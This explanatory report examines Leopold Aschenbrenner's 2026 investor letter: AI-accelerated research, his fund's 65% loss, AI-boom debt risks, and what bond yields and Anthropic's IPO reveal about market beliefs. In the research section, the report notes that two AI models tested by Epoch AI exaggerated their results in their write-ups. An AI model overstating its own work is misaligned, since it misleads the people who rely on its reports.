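Fast-growing companies could lose a larger share of their value, because more of it comes from payments in the distant future. If investors expected the $5 to grow by 3% a year forever, the share would be worth $100, and ending the payments after five years would reduce its value to $21. But a company whose profits immediately more than tripled, to $15.65 a year, would still be worth $62.50 even if it lasted only five more years. This is why Aschenbrenner wants assets that pay back their cost quickly, such as memory chip makers and firms that rent out computing power.

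Discounting also explains his view of bonds. He expects superintelligence to raise real interest rates, which would make distant payments worth less today. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today at a 3% rate but only $10 at 8%.

He gives other reasons why property and gold could lose value. Robots would make buildings cheap and let people put factories in deserts or at sea, so being near a city would matter less. This is plausible for a warehouse, but less so for a flat that is expensive because people want to live near each other. The gold forecast depends on an asteroid-mining industry that doesn't exist. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about a billion dollars and brought back roughly 120 grams of asteroid.

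### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The leading laboratories use AI a great deal. According to the letter's figures, as listed by 虎嗅网, Anthropic's agents were working 19 hours for every hour of a researcher's time by the end of August 2026, up from 0.2 hours in February. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Aschenbrenner is slightly more optimistic and expects a superhuman one by the end of 2027.

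Hours of work are a poor measure of progress. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in September, but Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts running time, not discoveries. An agent that runs all night and gets nowhere adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method in the same time.

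Code is a slightly better measure, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) gave an example in which researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. A standard economic formula raises 8 to the power of one half, the share of time they spent coding, to estimate that they are 2.8 times as productive. Other reasonable formulas give between 2.3 and 2.9. Under the first formula, the 45-fold increase in code that Anthropic has since reported would mean a 6.7-fold gain in productivity, but METR warned that new code may not be equivalent to old code, partly because AI can be wordy.

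Aschenbrenner accepts part of this objection. According to 晓静, he admits that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration but not stop it.

The best test is how fast the models themselves improve. According to 晓静's report on the letter, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the estimate is right, AI is speeding up its own development at one of the most advanced companies.

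Even so, it falls short of Aschenbrenner's central forecast that 2027 will bring three years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. His range is 1.8 to 6.2 years, according to 小小 (2026), in *巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言*. If the October rate continued, 2027 would bring 1.9 years of progress, close to the bottom of that range.

By his own account of effective compute, three years of growth at tenfold a year is a thousandfold increase. If hardware still contributes about threefold in 2027, better methods have to supply the other 300-fold or so, which means improving five times as fast as they used to. He estimates that they are now improving only two to three times as fast.

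The forecast that Claude will do 95% of Anthropic's research and development depends on a curve that Aschenbrenner admits in the letter he assumed, rather than finding the one that best matched the data. The curve is S-shaped, climbing slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. An S-curve that reaches 50% in June 2027 and 95% that November would be at only about 3% in December 2026. Nearly all of the climb is still to come, and measurements from the flat beginning of such a curve are of very little use for predicting when it will turn upward or whether the last few tasks will prove much harder than the rest.

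Anthropic's published estimate uses a looser standard. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Agents also do much better at some research jobs than others. In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks involved in running finished models for users. Checking training runs is useful, but it will not by itself produce a better method.

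In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they had already been exposed to it.

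This is the strongest evidence against Aschenbrenner's timetable, because recursive self-improvement depends more on new ideas than on code. But it comes from one problem, and AI has produced excellent ideas elsewhere. The letter cites about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Computers can check mathematical proofs, so an agent can try thousands of approaches and find out cheaply which ones fail. Testing an idea for training a large model, however, means paying for the training.

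Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar divide. Progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. The acceleration may be weaker in law or management, which AI would have to master before it could replace whole companies in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

The acceleration is hard to measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026, which compare how fast its models' test scores grew before and after a chosen date. Growth became 1.86 times as fast when that date was one model's release, but 4.28 times as fast when it was the next model's release, a few months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research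 were also getting harder to measure.

Aschenbrenner's earlier forecasts have done fairly well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight predictions from his 2024 essay and found three on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to judge. He has been less successful with politics. He expected the American government to take over the AI laboratories, and he argued against building huge data centers in the Gulf states. But Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the government has since approved large shipments of chips there.

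On this evidence, AI has probably made AI research at the leading companies about twice as fast. Superintelligence could arrive in 2028 if that speed-up keeps growing, but nobody has shown that it will.

### Would other companies lose their advantages?

Most large companies could survive even if superintelligence arrives on time. 小小 objects that a superintelligence able to do a company's work might still be unable to replace the company, because companies also depend on customers' trust, regulators' approval, physical networks and supply chains. Eli Lilly's patents, for example, legally bar a rival from selling a copy of one of its drugs, even if the rival understands the drug perfectly. The rival would need to invent a different drug and take it through clinical trials, which usually last for years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Even a clever newcomer would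 have to build the physical networks that railways and power companies already own.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots will eventually build those things too, and even patents expire. But each delay adds years of profit. In the discounting table, a company loses 68% of its value if it survives for five years and 21% if it survives for twenty.

His argument also applies to the companies he is betting on. According to 凤凰AI研究院, one analyst pointed out that if AI makes it easy to copy Nvidia's engineering, it should also make it easy to copy Anthropic's. In the letter, the investor compares AI developers to makers of jet engines, who earn good profits while the airlines that buy the engines compete on price. He thinks the newest model will always be able to do work that older ones can't, so the leaders will pull further ahead.

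That depends on rivals staying well behind, and the one clear mistake in his 2024 essay was predicting that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. The investor Gavin Baker praised the letter but made the related criticism that all three of the fund's main bets, on Anthropic, memory chips and rented computing power, depend on a few AI laboratories keeping control of prices.

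The revenue forecast has a similar problem. In one of Aschenbrenner's routes to $1 trillion, 50,000 people each use $20 million of Claude a year. By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or less than $900,000 a year. Its heaviest users reach about $23,000 a day, or $8.4 million a year. Usage in the leading laboratories has been doubling roughly every month, so their researchers could reach $20 million quite soon. But they don't pay list prices for their own company's product, and many of the outside customers who do would be the large companies that Aschenbrenner expects to lose most of their value.

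The letter also contains some mistakes. Aschenbrenner wrote that Nvidia had guaranteed at least $4.9 billion of revenue to Sharon AI, a computing company that was his fund's largest listed holding. According to the company's own filing, the maximum is $4.88 billion, and conditions apply. He also wrote that Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash. Its filing showed $131.9 billion at the end of September, before it raised money in its share sale. Neither error affects the argument about superintelligence, but the first presents a maximum as a minimum, and investors could lose money by believing it.

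If he is right about companies, their customers will gain part of what their owners lose. If Eli Lilly could no longer charge a high price for a drug, its shareholders would lose money, but patients would benefit greatly. Pension savers would lose money on their funds but pay less for what they buy. People who own few shares could be much better off if they still had an income, but the displacement spiral puts that income in doubt.

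### The fund's 65% loss

Aschenbrenner was writing to clients after his fund, which had grown to nearly $40 billion by the end of June, lost 67% in July. The fund lost 65% over the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*.

The fund lost so much because it had borrowed heavily and its protection failed. For every $100 of clients' money, it held about $160 of shares that it expected to rise and had sold short about $100 of shares that it expected to fall. The short positions should have made money in a crash. But the fund had bet against Micron to offset its stakes in two other memory chip makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, and Micron fell much less than they did. It had also bet against software and outsourcing companies, whose shares rose by 30% to 50%. A 30% fall in the shares it held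 and a 19% rise in those it had sold short would cost clients $67 of every $100.

The fund had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. It sold about $16 billion of them at a discount within 36 hours, according to 虎嗅网. About a day later, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, and the shares the fund had just sold rose by 15% to 29%.

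None of this is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because a fund can be right about a technology and still run out of cash before it is proved right. In August, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blamed strong conviction rather than the AI bet, according to *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026). He argued that such conviction leads managers to concentrate their holdings and borrow too much. The loss does show that Aschenbrenner badly misjudged how his own investments would behave over a few weeks, which should make readers warier of the letter's precise dates and prices than of its general direction.

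The fund's profits are no better as evidence for superintelligence. Its total return since it started was still 477.6% at the end of September, so $100 invested on the first day had become $578. It made much of that on memory chips, and those bets would pay off as long as companies built a lot of data centers. Clients who joined at the end of June had $35 left of each $100 they invested and needed a 186% gain to break even.

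Since July the fund has stopped borrowing and selling short, so it no longer bets directly against the companies Aschenbrenner expects to collapse. He told clients he hopes to resume those bets one day.

### If the boom fails

In an early 2026 note to clients, Jensen described an investment boom that could go wrong long before superintelligence arrives. He expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion in 2026, $240 billion more than in 2025. They were paying for it partly by sharply cutting buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares and so supports their price. They also needed much more money from outside, and Jensen wrote that global investors were "being asked to write huge checks".

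Demand for computing power far exceeded supply, and he agreed with the companies that investing as fast as possible was strategically necessary. But decisions that make sense for each company can still leave all of them with too many data centers, because none can risk building too few.

Investors were already nervous, and shares in Microsoft and AMD each fell by more than 10% when the companies reported small disappointments in their AI businesses. Jensen regarded such swings as normal in an investment boom and did not think they revealed much about the longer term.

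Officials have been worried for longer. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and the head of the International Monetary Fund compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. In September 2026 the general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in a speech summarized by Huxiu (虎嗅网) that the largest technology companies were investing more than their operations brought in and relying increasingly on debt and private credit.

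The American economy has come to rely on this spending. Jensen estimated that it added half a percentage point to growth in 2025 and would add a full point in 2026. Figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, also reported by 虎嗅网, suggest that his estimate was too low. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and investment in data centers and software for AI accounted for about three quarters of that growth. If this investment had stayed level, the economy would have grown by about 0.5%. However, if the calculation ignores imported equipment, the economy depends on this investment less than these figures suggest.

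If the four companies cut their investment back to its 2025 level, spending would fall by $240 billion. If American households also lost $10 trillion on their shares, they would spend $300 billion less, by the common rule of thumb that people spend three cents less for each dollar they lose. The total is about 1.7% of GDP, enough to cause a recession but probably not a disaster. Jensen drew the comparison with 2000, when falling share prices made people spend less and made it harder for companies to raise money.

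### How debt and circular deals would spread the losses

A company that builds a data center with its own cash can survive losing that money, but if it borrows, it can go bankrupt and leave its lenders with losses. For example, the owner of a $10 billion data center might borrow $8 billion at 8% interest and repay it over five years, before the chips become outdated. The payments would be about $2 billion a year, which the owner could make if the data center earned $2.5 billion a year after running costs. If earnings fell by 30%, to $1.75 billion, the owner couldn't pay. The lenders could seize the chips and sell them, but other lenders would be doing the same, which would push down the price.

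Many of those lenders are private credit funds, and as the Citrini scenario describes, some of them invest the savings of life insurance customers. A saver who has never bought a technology share can have money in a data center. If that investment loses money, the fund or insurer may have to sell something else to raise cash, which lowers the value of assets held by people who had nothing to do with AI. Aschenbrenner's fund went through a small version of this in July, when its brokers demanded more cash and it had to sell good investments at low prices.

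The AI companies have also tied their finances together through circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money to buy the supplier's products. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, for example, and OpenAI spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion, its shares go up, and its stake in OpenAI looks like a good investment. The sale is real, and if people pay enough to use OpenAI's models, the deal works out for everyone. If they don't, Nvidia loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. The Swiss bank UBS estimates, according to 虎嗅网, that this loop between the two companies accounts for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2026.

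Nvidia's arrangement with Sharon AI is similar. A promise of up to $4.88 billion in revenue makes it easier for a small company to finance a data center, but if other customers stay away, Nvidia may have to pay to support a buyer of its own chips.

Promises to buy computing power could spread losses even between companies not linked by loans or shared stakes. The letter discusses roughly $900 billion of such commitments, compared with Anthropic's $81 billion of annualized revenue. Aschenbrenner is not worried by the gap because he expects revenue to soar. Anthropic rents about 325,000 chips from SpaceX alone, for $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would have to break some of its commitments or find the money elsewhere, and suppliers that had borrowed in expectation of its rent would have trouble repaying their loans.

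Central banks usually respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, which makes debt payments more affordable. The Federal Reserve may have less freedom to cut than it had in 2008. It raised rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years, and with prices up 3.7% over the year to November, deep cuts could push inflation higher.

Ordinary savers would find it hard to avoid both routes to loss. Six companies with much at stake in AI make up about 28% of the S&P 500, so if their shares halved, an index fund would fall by 14% even if every other share held its price. Long-term government bonds are the traditional protection and would probably gain in a crash that led to lower interest rates, but Aschenbrenner expects them to be among the first assets that superintelligence wipes out.

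## Do market prices reflect these dangers?

The interest rates on thirty-year loans to the US government are public, so they give a way to check what investors as a whole expect, including the great majority who have never spoken publicly about superintelligence. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right, anyone who makes such a loan now is making a terrible mistake, but plenty of investors still do.

### Why a boom and extinction should both raise interest rates

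People have less reason to save if everybody is about to become much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. They also have less reason to save if everybody may soon be dead. In both cases people want to save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to find lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices could therefore help forecast advanced AI, whether it turns out well or badly.

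They rely on a standard formula for the real interest rate, *r*:

*r* = impatience + hazard rate + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is how much less people value a pleasure just because it comes a year later. The hazard rate here is the yearly chance that everybody dies. Growth is the yearly increase in what people consume. Aversion to uneven consumption is the gamma in Charles Jones's calculation. If it is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

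| Case | Impatience | Hazard rate | Aversion × growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no danger | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, some danger | 1% | 0.5% | 1 × 2% | 3.5% |
| Explosive growth, same danger | 1% | 0.5% | 1 × 10% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a higher aversion | 1% | 0.5% | 2 × 10% | 21.5% |

A 0.5% annual risk of extinction, or close to 10% over 20 years, adds only half a percentage point to the interest rate, while economic growth of 10% adds at least eight points. Interest rates should therefore rise sharply if investors expect an AI boom, but only slightly if they fear a catastrophe, unless they think it is very likely.

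A long-term rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over the life of the loan, so it should rise well before superintelligence arrives. If people expected 2% growth for ten years, 10% for the next twenty, and no danger, the 30-year rate would be about 8.3%. In an early version of the argument, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. (The efficient market hypothesis, or EMH, holds that prices already contain what investors collectively know.) They thought either such AI was unlikely to arrive for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

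### Long-term rates in late 2026

The US Treasury sells some bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return if held to maturity, is a real interest rate. The 30-year yield fell to −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). It was 2.31% in November 2024 (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2024) and about 2.95% on September 24, 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 10-year real yield reached 2.91% on December 2, up 1.06 percentage points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

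The formula gives a yield of about 3% for ordinary growth and no danger. But it is a poor guide to the normal level, because the 30-year yield had averaged only 1.14% by June 2026. If that average is normal, the extra 1.8 points need an explanation, and AI could be part of it.

Fear of extinction is hard to detect in bond prices because a buyer can't lose more than the bond's price. At a 3% yield, a promise of $100 in thirty years costs $41. If buyers come to think there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to receive the money, they will pay 10% less, or $37. That raises the yield only to about 3.4%. The 10-year real yield moved almost half as much in the week to December 2.

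The same calculation also works backward, from rates to the chance of extinction. A rise from 1.14% to 2.95% cuts the price of a promise to pay in 30 years by 41%, so if fear of extinction were the only cause, investors would be putting the chance of extinction at 41%. But there are much more ordinary causes. In September, oil cost more than $105 a barrel, inflation was high and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Expected inflation cannot explain the whole rise, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year rates since February was in real rates. But a central bank that raises its rates to fight inflation usually pushes up real rates too. So does heavy borrowing to build data centers, because it adds to the demand for savings whether or not lenders believe in superintelligence.

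Aschenbrenner's timetable is easier to test, because he expects superintelligence in 2028. In early December 2026, two-year US government bonds yielded 4.86% and ten-year bonds 5.07%, according to EconoTimes. Together these yields imply a rate of about 5.1% a year for the eight years after December 2028, or roughly 3% after subtracting the inflation that bond prices imply. By the formula, 10% growth in those eight years would require a real rate of 11%. A 50% chance of such growth would require more than 6%, but a 10% chance would require only about 3.6%. Bond investors as a group therefore don't seem to think explosive growth by 2029 is likely, though they could easily think it possible.

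### What bonds do when a new AI model comes out

Many things affect yields, so a better test is to look at how they move around the days when investors learn something new about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and tracks government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it.

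Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a drop of 0.1 points raises the price by about 2%.

To check whether this was luck, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the actual releases, and measured how yields changed around them. After a correction for the number of different bonds tested, a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time when looking 15 days either side of a release, and 13% of the time when looking 30 days either side. A second test, which shifts the yields forward and backward in time against the releases, gave 8% and 15%. This is respectable evidence, but it rests on few events, more than half of them in 2025.

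The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided by how AI forecasts changed around them. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when somebody will first announce a general AI system. Their typical forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier, and with the 15-day window, a result that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but leaving out certain groups of two or three made the effect statistically insignificant.

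According to the formula, news of faster AI progress should have raised yields, but yields fell. If the formula is right, each release made bond investors expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year, or lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start in 2022 with an estimate of almost 3% a year, or about 45% over 20 years, which is very hard to believe.

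The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". The post summarized the first version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi now argue that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. They can't tell from their data whether those investors expect something good or bad.

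### Other reasons for yields to fall

Economists have suggested several ways good news about AI could lower interest rates. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, Caleb Maresca suggests that AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares. People who depend on wages and keep their savings in safe bonds would expect to be poorer, so they would save more even while the economy grew. If so, falling yields reflect a fear much like the one in the Citrini scenario.

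Maresca had earlier published a model with the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before the technology arrives, because richer households will control more of the AI that replaces labor. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Since both models are reasonable but predict opposite effects, a change in yields is weak evidence for either.

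Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, offers a simpler explanation. Rich households save more of what they gain, so when AI makes shareholders richer, much of the money goes into safe assets such as government bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the finance professor Hanno Lustig and his coauthors Kung and Paron argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. There is some evidence against this. Credit default swaps insure investors against a borrower failing to repay, and the price of swaps on US government debt hardly changed around most releases.

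In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the large bond investment firm PIMCO expects people to save more as a precaution and the government's finances to look better, so AI could keep interest rates down for some years even if it raises growth later.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run or rent out, but rose around the release of open ones, which anybody can download. That would make sense if investors care about who gets the gains from AI as well as how large they are.

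Some details count against all of these explanations. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved clearly around the releases. It would be odd for AI news to affect government bonds but not Nvidia's shares, although their price is so volatile that a small effect would be hard to find. Yields also started to fall 10 to 15 days before a typical release. Some outside experts had early access to some models, so the news may have leaked, but bond traders were probably not the first to hear it.

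The formula may also be too simple. Uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects to own five cars has little reason to save for a sixth, but someone who expects doctors to sell an extra twenty healthy years in 2040 has a strong reason to save. However, Chow and colleagues compared many countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where growth is faster or where people expect it to be. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative link.

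### The September call to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly because of the risks, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Investors rarely get such a clear warning from the people running the companies they invest in.

Shares of companies that make chips or depend on AI construction fell when markets opened on Monday. In Asia, SK Hynix lost over 6% and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But the S&P 500 lost only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), less than a third of the Dow's fall the day after the Citrini essay in February.

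Some of the companies paying for the AI boom even gained. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from those they already had. Amazon's cash flow had similarly surged when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia would lose chip orders if the cloud companies stopped building.

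This looks like a calculation about spending. If investors had concluded that AI might kill them, they would have had as much reason to sell Alphabet as Nvidia, since they would not live to collect returns from either. A real slowdown might also make a catastrophe less likely, which ought to raise the price of nearly everything. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, since the companies had not announced any halt to training, and the small fall in the index suggests that many other investors doubted it too.

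The day's prices are hard to interpret, however. The 10-year Treasury yield touched 5% that Monday, oil was climbing because of the conflict in the Middle East, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on Wednesday. Any of these could explain a fall of half a percent.

### The demand for Anthropic's shares

Two months later, on November 19, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is more than 21 times its annualized revenue in October. Investors who paid that much must have expected many years of fast growth, so they can't have thought Amodei's slowdown would cost the company much.

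Investors' enthusiasm fluctuated. The shares fell 9.1% the next day, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026), and dropped below $83 within a week. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to a *Fortune* article that month on OpenAI's slowing revenue growth. The company was then worth around $2.2 trillion.

Investors could believe that AI might cause human extinction and still buy shares in a company whose own staff fear it. If everybody dies, money in a supermarket chain or a savings account will be as worthless as money in Anthropic, so the danger gives investors no reason to prefer one over another. They only need to compare what each will pay if people survive.

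Andrews and Farboodi use the same principle. If two bonds pay out on the same date, the chance that nobody will be there to collect affects both equally, so a change in that chance doesn't alter the ratio of their prices. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones and found some evidence that the ratio did change around AI releases, especially for longer bonds. If it did, a changing fear of extinction could not fully explain the fall in yields.

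Anthropic's share price therefore reflects the profits investors expect if the world survives, and almost nothing about how likely survival is. Even if the danger did lower the price directly, the effect would be hard to see. A 10% chance that the shares become worthless should reduce what a buyer would pay from $92 to about $83, and Anthropic's price moved by roughly as much on its second day.

### Why calm prices would not mean low risk

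A hedge is an investment that pays off when something goes wrong. Fire insurance is worth buying because the owner usually survives the fire, but no investor would survive extinction to collect on a hedge against it. Someone who expects extinction could borrow heavily and spend the money, but banks limit how much they lend, and a person who puts the risk at 10% still sees a 90% chance of having to repay.

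However, a trader who predicts the end of the world can profit before it happens if other investors later become worried too. When the real yield on 30-year bonds rose from 2.31% in November 2024 to 2.95% in September 2026, the price of a single payment due in thirty years fell by about 17%. A trader who had sold such bonds short could have made money, before costs, whatever caused the rise. If many well-funded traders were convinced that superintelligence was near, their bets should already have pushed yields up.

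Most investors who fear these dangers can't wait long enough to profit from betting on them. A trader may be right about 2035 and still lose money in 2027, and clients tend to withdraw after a bad year or two. Aschenbrenner expects bonds to crash, but his fund has not sold short since its huge loss in July.

Many investors on the other side of such a trade have no view on AI. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds for income that matches the payments they have promised to make decades from now. In September 2026 the US Treasury offered to buy back up to $6 billion of its bonds, but holders offered too few. Kotok guesses that they were holding the bonds to meet long-term promises and did not want to give them up. Such buyers may keep yields from rising much even if other investors become alarmed.

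These obstacles hardly apply to the warning that the AI boom could end in a crash. Investors would survive to collect on their bets, and they can bet on the next few years instead of the next few decades. Prices have reacted strongly to that danger. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that on November 5, after elections that raised the prospect of limits on data centers, an index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2%, and insurance against default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose to a record price. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, almost eight times as far as after the September warnings. Troise and Veiga attribute the wider slide partly to fears that AI companies' share prices and heavy spending were unjustified.

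## Should people who profit from AI be believed when they warn about it?

Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, less than a month after the company warned them that AI could endanger humanity. Several people who give such warnings own stakes in AI companies. Critics say these owners can't mean what they say, or that they are selling something. One way to check is to look at what the owners have done with their money.

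### What the warners own

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth promised to stop investing in companies that add to the AI race, but said he would still back start-ups working on safety or on narrow uses of AI. When he took public office that June, the UK government announced that he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large AI models or safety tools for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as some in Faculty that he could have kept. He received the June 2023 price even if the sale came later, and he arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI. Conjecture worked on alignment and Lakera on AI security, so before the sale Hogarth stood to profit from concern about AI's dangers as well as from its development.

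Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, funded AI companies because he was afraid of what they might build. He was an early backer of DeepMind and led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He worried even then that starting Anthropic was "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone hurry. By the spring of 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". An institute he co-founded had organized the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic had not signed it.

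Tallinn has since described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, so his investment hardly speeds them up. If so, it can't have given him much influence either, which fits his disappointment. He also argues that the world will need his donations most if AI advances quickly, when his shares should be worth most. He admits that this plan works badly if superintelligence comes very soon, because he may not be able to sell shares in private companies in time. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic when he had the chance, partly because he did not want to signal approval or become biased in its favor.

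Elon Musk signed the same open letter. He had founded X.AI weeks earlier, on March 9, 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. People often get this order wrong and accuse him of calling for a pause and then starting an AI company. By April he had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for X.AI (Fortune, 2023). The company launched publicly in July.

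Paul Tudor Jones said in May 2026 that he had recently bought more AI shares, in baskets rather than individually, and that the rally had "another year or two to run", according to MEXC's *Paul Tudor Jones Says AI Bull Market Has Another Year or Two* (2026). In the same interview, he said the United States needed to regulate AI "tomorrow", Aesop Academy (2026) reported.

His firm's filings make him look less like a simple enthusiast. HedgeTrace's *TUDOR INVESTMENT CORP ET AL Q4 2025 Filing* (2026) shows that the firm held put options on about 6.2 million Nvidia shares at the end of 2025. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the shares fall. According to HoldingsIntel, the firm more than doubled its ordinary Nvidia holding in the second quarter of 2026, then cut it by over a third in the third quarter, to about 1.5 million shares worth $338 million. Those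 shares were 0.4% of its reported holdings. The filings leave out short sales and many other positions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firm gains or loses overall when AI shares rise.

According to Fortune (2024), Greg Jensen put his own money into OpenAI's first funding round almost a decade before the report, and later wrote one of the first checks for Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time of that round, so the money may have been a gift rather than an investment. Bridgewater also uses AI to manage clients' money, including in a fund of about $2 billion that relies on machine learning for its decisions.

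Leopold Aschenbrenner has the largest stake in AI's success. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and in his letter he tells clients that superintelligence will ruin most companies and that they own part of a company likely to build it. When he wrote the letter, he had just lost 65% in a quarter and needed his existing clients to stay. He was not looking for new ones, since the fund is closed to new money for now, as Dina reports.

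### Four explanations and what each predicts

There are four common explanations for why someone would both fund AI and warn about it. They can overlap, but each predicts somewhat different behavior.

| Explanation | What the speaker should do if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Say the same thing in private, and before owning any shares; accept losses to reduce the danger |
| Advertising | Speak up most when selling shares or products; stress how powerful the product is more than its faults |
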